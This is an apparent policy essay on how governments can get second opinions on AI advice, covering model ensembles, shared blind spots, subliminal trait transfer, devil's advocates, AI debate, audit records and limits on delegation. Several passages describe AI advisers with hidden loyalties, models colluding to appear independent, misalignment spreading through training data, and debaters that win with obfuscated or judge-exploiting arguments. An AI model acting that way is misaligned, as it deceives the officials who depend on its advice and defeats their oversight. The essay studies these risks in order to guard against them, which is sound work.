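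The procedure performs badly when the AI is wrong. In the worked example, the right answer is then chosen only if both people find it, which happens 49% of the time, while one person working alone is right 70% of the time. In the real data, when the AI was wrong, the procedure scored about 12 points below ordinary AI advice and 17 points below people without AI. It still scored higher overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. An adviser that is accurate except on the few questions that affect its own aims would look excellent under this procedure, and its answers to those questions would prevail more often than they would against a person who had formed her own view. A ministry should therefore not let agreement with the AI settle decisions in which the AI or its supplier has a stake.

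### What happens when people combine models

Researchers have mostly tested combinations of models on questions with known answers, and the results depend on which models they choose and how they combine the answers. *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (2026) reports one comparison in which the best single model scored 38%, an equal mixture of seven models scored 44%, and a mixture of models chosen to complement one another scored 50%. In another comparison, which included a much stronger model, that model alone scored 79% and the best mixture scored 81%. A method that selected models for diversity scored 74%, which was worse than using the strongest model alone.

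*Mixture-of-Models* (2026) compared several different models with copies of the best one, using the same procedure, and attributes the gain to the variety of models. The voting rule also mattered. On a mathematics competition, removing a rule that made each extra vote for the same answer more expensive cut the best score from 82.5% to 78.3%. *RAL2M* warns that simple voting often gains little over the strongest model, and can do worse when several similar, weaker models outvote it.

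Some systems have another model pick the best answer, which can reduce the variety again. According to *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), model judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves. Kim and colleagues found in their own data that this happens because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake.

Letting the models discuss a question can also make their answers more alike. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), panels of AI agents scored a piece of work, read a summary or copy of one another's verdicts, and scored it again, for five rounds. In most cases the spread of their scores fell by about half or more.

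The panels that reviewed computer code cut the overall rate of security flaws by up to half. But certain kinds of flaw became more common in the code they approved, and several of these recurred across models from different companies. On panels that screened job applicants, the researchers told one agent to favour certain groups, and removed the instructions after two rounds. The other agents picked up the bias and kept it after the instructions were gone. On panels that reviewed scientific papers, the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring research fields widened from round to round.

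Ganesh and colleagues then gave different models to different members of the same panel, and all three problems persisted. They tested only openly available models, so a panel of the leading closed models might do better. But Kim and colleagues found that accurate models share more mistakes, which is a reason to doubt it. If a minister's office wants three opinions, it should collect all three answers before showing any model another's answer.

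### Traits that pass from one model to another

Companies often train a new model partly on text that an older model has written. The new model can pick up traits that a reader would not find in the text. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) trained a "student" model on number sequences written by a "teacher" model that preferred owls, and the student came to prefer owls too. Misaligned behaviour can also spread this way.

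Filtering the text does not reliably prevent this. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase ordinary passages. Training a student model on accurate paraphrases raised its preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points, even when the passages expressed dislike of the animal.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that traits can pass from a teacher model to an unlike student, which matters to anyone choosing models from two companies. Early experiments had suggested that teacher and student had to start from the same model. The effect was much weaker between unlike models, though. When teacher and student were the same small model, the student's preference rose above that of every comparison model in 97% of runs, typically by 35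 percentage points. When they had different architectures, this happened in 14% of runs, typically by 2.5 points.

Researchers still disagree about the cause of subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a way of retraining that saves computation by adjusting a small add-on and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Tang and colleagues saw the effect in one small model without LoRA, so LoRA cannot be the whole explanation. The traits in these studies are simple, and according to Nature Asia's summary of the peer-reviewed paper by Cloud and colleagues, researchers still need to find out how more complex traits might pass between models.

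A liking for owls is very different from a hidden loyalty that appears only when a certain company's interests are at stake, and the experiments do not show that today's commercial models share such a loyalty. Still, they give buyers a good reason to ask each supplier which other models' output it trained on, because two brands trained on the same model's output are a poorer check on each other than a buyer might assume.

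### Shared blind spots and cooperating models

Consulting more models makes a decision worse in one respect if they all have the same blind spot, because people find unanimous advice hard to resist. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 348 people predicted things such as whether a stranger earned over $50,000, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and then answered again. The table covers cases in which a participant's first answer was right and most of a three-AI panel was wrong.

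| Task | Kept the right answer, all three AIs wrong | Kept the right answer, one AI dissented |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |

The advisers were simple statistical models whose reasons a language model put into words. Participants knew little about the strangers, so an official who knows her subject may defer to the advisers less often. Still, a single dissent made a large difference, and a panel of models that all make the same mistake would never produce one.

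It is hard to know how often models share a blind spot. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) re-examined data that Kim and colleagues had used, allowing for differences in question difficulty. Much of the apparent excess agreement vanished, and for some pairs it turned slightly negative. Models may fail together simply because a question is hard. But the researchers also found that OpenAI's models looked unrelated when analysed alone and similar when other companies' models were included for comparison. If all the models in a sample fail on the same questions, the method rates those questions as hard and cannot detect a shared fault.

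For someone choosing between two models, it hardly matters why both fail on the same hard questions, since the second model does not help with them either way. The reason matters more when choosing between a second model and an analyst. If the questions are simply hard, the analyst will probably fail on them too, but if the models share a fault, she may not. The practical lesson from Jo and colleagues is to include people and dissimilar models in any test of a government's tools, since a test of only three near-copies could make them look independent.

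Cooperation between models would be worse than a shared blind spot. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), researchers had models play games where the aim was to match the other player's choice. Different models matched 53% of the time on average, compared with 31% for people. When the aim was to differ, nearly every pair matched less often than it did without that aim.

The researchers set these aims, so the result is evidence that the models can conspire, not that they tend to. But it means that two models' similarity can vary, so measuring it once is not enough. Cooperating models could disagree on ordinary questions, which would make them look independent, and agree on the few that affected their aims. The error correlation from a thousand routine questions would not reveal this, but a person who had judged the same evidence without any model might notice it.

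### Three arrangements and what they cost

A government could give each official several models, give each department a different one, or keep a group of analysts who work without AI.

Giving each user several models is the only one of these arrangements that shows disagreements directly to the person writing the brief. Tsuchiya and Baba found that three AIs made people more accurate than one did in two of their three tasks, by 3 or 4 points, and that five were no better than three. When a panel of five split three to two, its advice did not improve accuracy. Reading two extra answers is a much bigger burden than paying for them.

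Using several models also lets people pick the answer they like. Suppose each of three models has a 20% chance of giving an answer that supports an official's mistaken view. If the answers are independent, the chance that at least one supports it is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. She could then attach that answer to her brief and truthfully say she had consulted three models. Tsuchiya and Baba cite earlier research in which people who evaluated several opinions and chose among them rarely did better than a simple average. Deciding in advance how to combine the answers, and sending all three up with the brief, would remove most of the temptation to choose a favourable one.

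Giving departments different models adds no reading time for users, and it prevents one bad update or one supplier's slant from affecting every department at once. Whitehall already has some of this variety. But each official still sees only one answer, so a department cannot tell from its own tool that the advice is slanted. Disagreement between the models appears only when two departments answer the same question and someone compares their papers.

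Both arrangements mean approving more models for sensitive papers. The central version of Redbox offered models from three companies, so approval is feasible for ordinary government documents. A classified network may offer fewer models, and some may be older. An older model is worth adding if its mistakes are unlike the main model's. But one that is merely a weaker version of the main model can do harm if the official gives both answers equal weight, as the table of variances shows.

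Analysts who work without AI are the most expensive option, because their work takes as long as it did before AI tools. They are also the best protection against models that share a blind spot or cooperate with each other. They would need to work from original documents, because reading papers that colleagues had drafted with AI would make them less independent. A ministry could not afford such analysts for every brief, but it could reserve them for decisions that are hard to reverse and for decisions about AI itself, where a misaligned model would have the most to gain.

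If a ministry can add only one thing to a good model on such a decision, an analyst who writes down her view before seeing the model's answer looks like a better choice than a second model of the same kind. The evidence for this comes from medical diagnoses, simple predictions and arithmetic, because researchers have not compared these arrangements on policy advice. The ministry also needs people who can do the work unaided, and it is less likely to have them the longer its staff rely on summaries.

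## Adversarial second opinions

A reviewer giving an adversarial second opinion has to argue against the first advice even if it seems right. A minister who asks for one will therefore hear an objection, but it may not be a good one. An analyst who writes down her own view before reading the model's, unlike such a reviewer, may turn out to agree with it.

### Four ways to get one

Suppose the British trade official's brief recommends that the minister raise customs delays before any other barrier.

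To use a human red team, the minister's office picks people who had no part in the brief and gives them the same twelve documents. They work separately and write down what they would recommend. They then meet the official, and each side defends its reading. The minister receives both papers, and the whole process can take weeks.

A devil's advocate is a person or small standing office whose job is to disagree. The advocate reads the brief, picks the assumption its conclusion most depends on (say, that the exporters' complaints are recent) and argues that it is false. This takes little new analysis, so an afternoon may be enough.

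The official can instead spend a few minutes pasting the brief into a second model and asking it for the strongest objections. Anthropic did something similar when it had Claude review its August 2026 risk report. But unless the official also uploads the twelve documents, the model can criticise only what is in the brief. She also decides which objections to pass on, so she can leave out one that would mean another day's work for her.

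In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. Both usually open at the same time, so that neither gains by going last, and then answer each other for a fixed number of rounds. The rules in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) let an AI debater concede smaller points but not its assigned answer. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They hoped that a capable opponent could expose a false argument more easily than its author could keep it consistent.

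### Team B

The best-documented human red team examined American estimates of Soviet nuclear strength. Those estimates had been far too low in the 1960s. In 1964 the official forecast was that the Soviet Union would have 400 to 700 intercontinental missiles by mid-1970, but it had 1,371. By 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, thought the agencies were still underrating the build-up and asked for a competing analysis. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, put them off, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976.

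Bush's staff and the board set up three outside teams, known together as Team B. One studied missile accuracy, another studied air defences, and the third studied what the Soviet leaders wanted. All three saw the agencies' data and wrote their drafts separately while the agencies prepared the regular annual estimate. The two sides then met formally three times.

According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), the technical teams did useful work, with give-and-take on both sides, but the team on Soviet objectives did not. Its members all came from one end of the range of opinion, which settled the outcome in advance. It spent much of its effort attacking old estimates, although its task was to offer alternatives to parts of the current one. The agencies sent fairly junior specialists to argue against famous and articulate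 outsiders, and someone leaked a one-sided account to the press.

Three senators added their own views and disagreed about whether a red team should be balanced. Gary Hart thought the exercise was a cover for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker. Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that anyone who wants to know why past estimates went wrong should naturally pick people who had disagreed with those estimates. Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee had judged the procedure without asking who was right about the Soviet Union, and said nobody can rate an estimate's quality without knowing its accuracy.

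Moynihan has a point, because a red team that shares the first team's assumptions is not much use. But critics chosen for their opinions would probably have reached the same conclusion whatever the data showed. Their conclusion is therefore hardly evidence, and a reader can learn only from their arguments.

The CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* finds that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the 1976 estimate proved wrong, and that its errors on specific weapons always exaggerated the threat. Team B expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but it had 235. Team B also described a relentless military build-up just after Soviet leaders had slowed the growth of spending. It even found it ominous that there was no evidence of a new Soviet method for detecting submarines. The CIA published this history and had been Team B's main target, so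 its tone should be treated with some caution, but the bomber count is hard to dispute.

Team B changed the official estimates only slightly. It encouraged the Air Force's intelligence chiefs, who already held similar views, and led the CIA to hedge more in some of its statements about Soviet aims. That hedging made the advice less accurate.

### Warnings that nobody acted on

In 1974, Israel's military intelligence directorate set up a permanent devil's advocate unit to check and contradict the assessments of its other branches, as the magazine Al Majalla recounts. The directorate had failed to foresee Egypt's attack on Yom Kippur the year before, and an inquiry had recommended a unit to prevent another such failure. The unit is called Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly that the opposite turned out to be true.

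Fifty years after that war, the unit did its job, but its warnings made no difference. Its head warned four times in the three weeks before 7 October 2023 that Hamas could soon start a confrontation, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, which cites Channel 12. Two of the warnings were letters to all the senior decision-makers in the army and the government. The Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation, notes that many junior analysts and border sentries also raised the alarm and that their superiors ignored them.

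The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures* attributes the failures partly to a hierarchy that suppressed dissent and partly to the form of the warnings. Staff passed on single reports without context, which were not enough to persuade anyone to act. The unit's former head argues that a strategic warning has to combine all the sources.

Whether it was unreasonable to ignore the unit also depends on how many false alarms it had raised, which outsiders cannot easily count. An office that must always contradict the prevailing view will often be wrong, and generals who know this can dismiss a true warning as routine.

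### Believing the objection

Psychologists have tested whether a devil's advocate who is only playing a part affects people differently from someone who believes the argument. Charlan Nemeth describes one of her experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Participants considered a legal case with what they believed were other people, but the researchers had written the others' arguments in advance. On the first ballot, each participant learned that two of the others also favoured low compensation. In some groups another person argued for high compensation, either because he believed in it or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. He used exactly the same words in both cases. Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case.

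The role-played objection mainly led people to think of more reasons for the view they already held. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) then tested whether this was because nobody knew what the devil's advocate really thought. They compared advocates whose true opinion matched the assigned one, was the opposite, or was unknown, and measured how many solutions people produced and how good these were. The sincere dissenter still did better. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that a person who truly disagrees stimulates other people's thinking, but nobody can properly argue with someone who is pretending.

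A model told to attack a brief is an assigned dissenter, and the official who wrote the instruction knows it. Nemeth's findings suggest that she may read its objections mainly to find replies to them. A model that recommended something different before seeing the brief would be closer to a sincere dissenter, although nobody has shown that readers treat the two differently.

Telling a model to attack a brief may also affect how well it argues. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models were less persuasive when they argued against their own beliefs, in debates judged by another language model. It did not measure accuracy. If this holds more widely, a critic that agrees with the brief will attack it less persuasively. That would do no harm when the brief is right, but when both models have made the same mistake, the minister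 would get a weak critique of a brief that needs a strong one.

Intelligence agencies count devil's advocacy among their structured analytic techniques, set procedures meant to stop analysts settling on an answer too early. Controlled tests tend to be small and to use ordinary groups. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Some used a devil's advocate, and others used dialectical inquiry, in which people build a rival plan on opposite assumptions and argue over both. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer. Every group used one of the two methods, so the experiment does not show that either beats ordinary discussion.

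### A model as the devil's advocate in a meeting

A model can also raise objections while people are still deciding. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) put 414 people into groups of three to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. Each person saw six facts about every candidate, four that the whole group saw and two that only they saw. Each person's own facts pointed to a different candidate, so a group could find the best one only by pooling what its members knew.

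In two thirds of the groups, OpenAI's GPT-5 monitored the chat. After each new message it scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100: summarising the discussion, nudging a quiet member and playing devil's advocate. Playing devil's advocate scored highest when people agreed quickly without considering alternatives. If the top score passed 70, GPT-5 wrote a message making that intervention. It had no information about the candidates' qualities, so it could not reveal the answer.

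All three members chose the right candidate in 15 of 46 groups without the model (32.6%) and in 52 of 92 groups with it (56.5%). This is a large gain, but the experiment does not show that the objections caused it, because nearly everyone also received summaries. Groups with the model also had more than four times the odds of voting unanimously, which a group had to do to count as correct. Part of the gain may therefore come from the model helping groups reach agreement, which is almost the opposite of a devil's advocate's purpose. Groups whose model wrote to everyone shared more private facts about the best candidate (2.3 on average against 1.7), which is better evidence that the discussion itself improved.

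Junior members of a group may gain most from a model that objects. In interviews for *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior participant said the model made them feel less alone in disagreeing. But juniors also called its effect on decisions subtle, and one thought it better to save their energy if the outcome would be the same. An official who wants to question a minister's favourite plan might value a model that raises the awkward point first, provided the minister does not treat its objection as a formality.

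### Two models before a human judge

Debate seems to make judges more accurate when the debaters have information the judge lacks. The first experiments, which used short debates about a text, found no benefit. Later experiments found one when debaters could quote from a passage hidden from the judge. Khan and colleagues confirmed this in 2024 and found that making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. In the same year, Kenton and colleagues also tested mathematics, coding and logic, and found smaller gains over a single adviser. Where the debaters had no hidden text, judges did not consistently do better with a debate than when they answered the question themselves.

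A minister will never read the twelve documents, so he is in much the same position as a judge who cannot see the passage. Debate could help him by getting someone to quote the minutes that the first brief left out.

Two later studies used topics on which people already hold opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical of those views. Participants judged claims about the disease true or false, then questioned either two copies of GPT-4o arguing opposite sides or one copy arguing a side chosen at random. The models could cite reference sources. The study ran 448 sessions of each method.

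| Judges | Debate: correct before and after | Single adviser: correct before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate made judges more accurate, not just less sure, and gave them a better sense of when they were right. The Brier score for their final confidence was 0.231, against 0.335 with a single adviser (lower is better). They were still overconfident, especially when more than 80% sure. The main benefit was that fewer judges abandoned a right answer. Among judges with mainstream views, a correct judge switched to the wrong answer in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with one adviser.

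The comparison is hard on the single adviser, which was wrong half the time by design. From the published counts, 84% of judges finished with the right answer when it argued the true side and 37% when it argued the false one. If an adviser is right a share *q* of the time, its judges would therefore be correct in

0.37 + 0.47*q* of cases

This exceeds the debate's 70% once *q* is above about 0.7. On these figures, people do better with a debate only if the adviser would be wrong more than about three times in ten. Most summaries of trade documents are more reliable than that. The case for debate is stronger when a tool's accuracy is unknown, or when the tool or its maker has a stake in the answer.

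In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, on ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know well. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate with three short turns per side, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

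The people who saw debates started below the 50% expected from guessing, partly because the researchers had arranged for about half the judges to hold false beliefs about the subject. Some of the 16-point gain may be mistaken people becoming undecided, and choosing correctly between two statements 58% of the time is still poor judgement. Carro and colleagues raised accuracy to 65.3% by combining several people's votes and giving some votes more weight than others. Accuracy on a related point that the debate had not covered rose by about 8 points, which was not statistically significant.

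### When the better argument is false

Debate works only if the truth is easier to argue for than falsehood. This seems to hold for people but is less clear for models. In one persuasion experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), human persuaders did significantly better when they argued for the truth, and language models did not. Across the experiments with models, people already confident of the truth were harder to mislead, but truth and falsehood were equally persuasive to people who were unsure, as decision-makers usually are when they ask for advice.

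A false argument can also win by being hard to check. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes research on these "obfuscated arguments." In a debate about customs law, for instance, a model defending the wrong reading of a rule could cite six provisions that each take an hour to look up. Training may make this problem worse. Carro and colleagues cite experiments in which debaters trained to persuade a weaker AI judge became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

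Unequal debaters cause a simpler problem, as the agencies found when they sent junior analysts to face Team B. A ministry that uses its best model to defend a brief and an old, cheap one to attack it will mostly learn which model argues better. Researchers avoid this in experiments by using the same model on both sides, but then neither debater can raise a fact that the model does not know.

### Judges that resemble the debaters

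Busy officials will be tempted to let a third model pick the winner of a debate, because reading debates takes time. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped model judges much less reliably than it helped human judges. In one set of tests, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the fall could be due to chance. Both models scored far higher than the human judges before debate, so there were fewer mistakes for debate to correct.

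Model judges' preference for models like themselves, mentioned earlier, is a further problem. Goel and colleagues, who reported it in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity by how often two models give the same answer beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time on questions with three wrong options. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of questions and both would pick the same wrong option on 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 = 1.3%, so they would agree on 65.3%. If they actually agree on 83%, their similarity is (0.83 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.5.

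Without an answer key, nine models then marked other models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions. Every judge tended to give higher marks to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. Models similar to the judge are often accurate too, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, even though the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

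Goel and colleagues tested how models mark answers, not how they judge debates, and the models they used are now old. But a judge that accepts a wrong answer because it would have made the same mistake is unlikely to be persuaded by a critic that attacks it. If the first adviser and the judge come from the same model family, the judge already leans towards the adviser's answer.

### What readers do with two opinions

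Suppose the minister does read both opinions on whether a foreign parliament will ratify an agreement by June. The model is right on 80% of such questions, the second adviser is right on 70%, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree in 38% of cases, and in those cases the model is right (0.8 × 0.3)/0.38 = 63% of the time. A minister who knows only the two verdicts should therefore always follow the model, but the second opinion can help him decide when to check its answer. The model is wrong in 37% of the cases where they disagree and in only about 10% of those where they agree. If a check takes an hour and an error wastes five, he should check only when they disagree.

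People do not use second opinions this way when they cannot check further. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) had people decide whether film reviews were positive or negative with an AI's recommendation. When the researchers always showed a second opinion too, people followed the AI less, both when it was wrong and when it was right. Overall accuracy did not change significantly. Decisions took longer, and people became more confident in the answers they got right. It made no difference whether the researchers attributed the second opinion to a person or to another AI. Lu and colleagues think accuracy did not improve mainly because second opinions often contradicted correct advice.

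In a further experiment, people could choose whether to ask for a second opinion. Those who asked followed wrong advice less without rejecting more good advice, but only when the second adviser agreed with the AI fairly often. People who choose to ask may also be more careful than those who don't. Asking only when in doubt would suit an official who knows the subject and can sense when something in a brief is odd, but it would not help when a confidently worded brief leaves something out.

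Agreement between advisers may affect readers more than conflict does. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI assessed each listing's pictures and written details separately, then combined the two assessments into one recommendation. The researchers expected people who could see the assessments conflict to correct the AI's mistakes more often, but found no sign of this. When people could see that the assessments agreed, however, they corrected wrong advice less often. The comparison rests on only sixteen listings where the AI was wrong. If the result holds, a critic who endorses a bad brief leaves readers worse off than if they had no critic.

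People do not always choose the adviser who agrees with them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants facing moral dilemmas could consult an AI that shared their values and their decision, one that shared only their decision, or one that shared their values but argued for the other decision. They picked the last in 40% of cases, the one that shared both in 31% and the one that shared only their decision in 29%. This suggests that a minister is more likely to read an objection that appeals to his own values, though it doesn't show that the objection would change his mind. For a minister who cares about small exporters, such an objection could argue that the brief's plan would hurt them, rather than that he should care about something else.

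### When an objection carries information

An objection is evidence against a brief only if the critic objects more often to bad briefs than to good ones. Suppose one brief in five is seriously wrong, and a critic is free to report that she has found no serious problem. She objects to 90% of the wrong briefs and to 30% of the sound ones. After an objection, the chance that the brief is wrong is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 43%

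and after she reports no problem, it is about 3%. If her instructions require her to object every time, the chance after an objection is still 20%, exactly what it was before. The minister then has to judge the arguments himself, and he may not have the time or knowledge. A ministry that uses a model as its critic should therefore ask it whether the brief has a serious fault before asking for the case against it.

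The critic also needs something the first adviser lacked, such as the original documents or knowledge of the subject. Carro and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The technical Team B panels had outside expertise on measurable questions, which may be why they were useful. There was less evidence about Soviet intentions that could have forced either side to give way.

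The person who receives the objection must also have a reason to answer it. The head of Israel's unit had access to the country's top decision-makers and still changed nothing. A rule requiring a reply to the critic's main point before a decision went ahead would at least have ensured that someone read the letters.

A critic that makes the same mistakes as the first adviser does the most damage when it finds nothing wrong. Suppose 20% of briefs are wrong, and a good critic objects to 90% of the wrong briefs and 30% of the sound ones. When it reports no problem, the chance that the brief is wrong is about 3.4%. Now suppose a second critic cannot see the fault in half of the wrong briefs and objects to those only as often as it objects to sound ones. It then objects to 60% of wrong briefs overall, and when it reports no problem, the chance that the brief is wrong is 12.5%, nearly four times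 as high. Both critics send the minister the same report, so he cannot tell which one he is relying on.

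## Records, audits and limits on what is delegated

Officials get a second opinion only if they choose to, and on a busy day they may not. A department can also set rules for every brief, and outsiders can test the AI tool.

### What "human in the loop" leaves open

Official guidance mostly relies on a "human in the loop", a person who reviews the AI's output before anyone acts on it. AlgorithmWatch examined guidance in three countries. Britain's AI Playbook requires "meaningful human control at the right stages" and requires officials to review and validate outputs, which assumes that a reviewer can tell what the AI contributed. Germany's federal guidelines call for human oversight and traceable results, but let each authority decide which steps can use AI without making a result untraceable. They also advise officials to phrase a question in several ways, which can expose a slant that is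 not apparent from a single answer. Switzerland's competence centre for AI says officials must be able to justify any decision based on generative AI. AlgorithmWatch considers this promising but wants more concrete proposals for how officials can meet the requirement.

A requirement for human review can be met by a manager who skims a brief and approves it, or by one who checks every fact but misses a slant. Labelling a brief as AI-assisted also does little unless readers know how to treat it differently.

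### Records, and comparing them across users

*Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers* (Helming and Marsh, June 2026) sets out AlgorithmWatch's own guidelines, which are more specific about what the reviewer should look for. They apply whenever a chatbot could affect the goal of a piece of work, whose interests count, which options are considered or how a recommendation is justified. Copying figures into a table is usually exempt.

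One named person, the owner, is responsible for how the team uses the chatbot. She challenges its answers and keeps a short record of what it contributed, what she accepted or doubted, and which other ways of framing the issue she considered. A second person checks the record and sends the work back if it doesn't show that she really challenged the answers.

Helming and Marsh illustrate this with an invented transport official, Alex, who is briefing a minister on traffic congestion. Before opening the chatbot, Alex lists the groups affected and the trade-offs between them, and sends the list to his manager. The chatbot recommends charging drivers when he asks for the best approach, but public transport when he asks for one that limits costs for poorer commuters. Alex marks everything he adds to his list after using the chatbot, so his manager can see where it changed his view. She concludes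 that the chatbot had too much influence on the shortlist, and decides to ask outside experts for their own proposals before showing them the department's.

Owners can record only what they notice, so if neither Alex nor the chatbot thinks of shopkeepers, his record will not mention them. A full log of prompts and answers would let a colleague find the gap later. But officials who know that someone may read their half-formed thoughts could switch to private accounts, which leave no official record. One version of Redbox kept every exchange, and the other kept only the last 30 days. A sensible compromise would be to keep full logs only for decisions that are hard to reverse.

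Convergence, where many officials get the same framing from the same tool, can be seen only by comparing several users' work, so under the guidelines, teams also review samples together from time to time. In the invented example, the team looks at six briefs on traffic. Most chatbot answers began with congestion charges, sometimes even when the prompt mentioned fairness. Retailers and disability groups appeared only when someone asked about them.

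A small sample of briefs can be enough to show that an AI tool strongly favours one option. Suppose officials working without AI would put congestion charges first in one brief out of four. The chance that at least five of six independent briefs would do so is then about 0.5%. The team checking the briefs needs older ones to estimate the one-in-four rate. It must also find out whether the common answer is wrong, since congestion charges may be the best policy, but it can investigate that once instead of six times.

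The guidelines are plausible, but Helming and Marsh offer no trial of them. AlgorithmWatch itself asks whether documentation changes behaviour or just creates paperwork.

### Limits on what the AI sees and decides

A review finds a problem after the tool has given its advice. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) analyses how to limit the damage beforehand. In its model, a designer delegates a decision to an AI without knowing whether the AI shares the designer's aims or works against them. The designer cannot check the AI's reasoning case by case, but can fix how many cases it approves and limit how informative its data are.

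Their example concerns medical treatment, but the same numbers work for export grants. Suppose 900 firms apply, and 400 would use a grant well while 500 would waste it. Each good grant gains the ministry one point and each wasted grant loses one. Funding every firm would lose 100 points overall, so without further information the ministry should fund none.

If the AI sees the firms' full files, it can tell exactly which ones would use a grant well. The ministry could instead show it only which firms have signed export orders. Suppose 150 firms have them, and all 150 would use a grant well. Of the other 750, 250 would too, but the AI cannot tell which. The last column of the table is for a cautious ministry that gives the worst case a weight of 5/8 and the best case 3/8.

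| Arrangement | AI shares the ministry's aims | AI works against them | Weighted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grants | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 400 grants, full files | +400 | −400 | −100 |
| 150 grants, full files | +150 | −150 | −37.5 |
| 150 grants, signed orders only | +150 | −50 | +25 |

Restricting the files makes the AI safer for each point of benefit, whereas capping the number of grants reduces the gain and the possible loss in the same proportion. With the files restricted, a helpful AI can still find 150 good firms, but a hostile one can no longer identify the firms that are certain to fail. If it picks from the 750 firms without orders, it gets about 50 good firms and 100 bad ones. Fudenberg and Liang prove that, for a designer with these weights, no other combination of cap and restriction does better.

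When most applicants should be refused, the best restriction is to show the AI evidence that can identify a clear success but not evidence that can identify a clear failure. When most should be accepted, the best restriction is the reverse.

Fudenberg and Liang also work out which groups of cases to delegate first. The AI is safest to use where the base rate is close to one half. In their medical example, treatment helps 4/9 of younger adults, 7/10 of the middle-aged and 1/10 of the oldest patients, so a designer who becomes more cautious should stop using the AI for the oldest group first and for the youngest last. Even under the tightest restriction, a hostile AI would harm nine out of ten of the oldest patients it treats.

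These limits have to be adapted for briefings, because a minister asks for an account of a situation, not for 150 approvals. The nearest equivalent of a cap is to let the tool find and sort passages but not recommend an option. The nearest equivalent of a restricted file is to withhold from the tool the minister's name and known opinions, which it doesn't need to assess evidence but could use to persuade him.

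The model also assumes that the designer knows how much each piece of information reveals, but a capable language model might infer the hidden facts from the visible ones. It treats an AI as either wholly helpful or wholly hostile, so it doesn't cover a tool with a mild commercial slant. Fudenberg and Liang leave such partial alignment to future work.

### Limits on how far advice moves the reader

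*Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) describes a limit that the decision-maker applies when reading advice. In its model, the adviser reports its honest view with a known probability, α, and otherwise may report anything. A decision-maker who wants the best guaranteed result should believe moderate reports and treat extreme ones as if they were less extreme. The range of reports she believes is called the trust region.

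In their main example, a doctor decides whether to order further tests after an AI has read an X-ray. She has her own evidence, and the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. If α is above one half, the lowest report she should take at face value is

(√((1 − α)(1 + 2α)) − (1 − α)) / 2α

and the highest is one minus that.

| Chance that the adviser is aligned | Reports to take at face value |
|---|---|
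| 50% or less | None |
| 75% | 36% to 64% |
| 90% | 24% to 76% |
| 99% | 8% to 92% |

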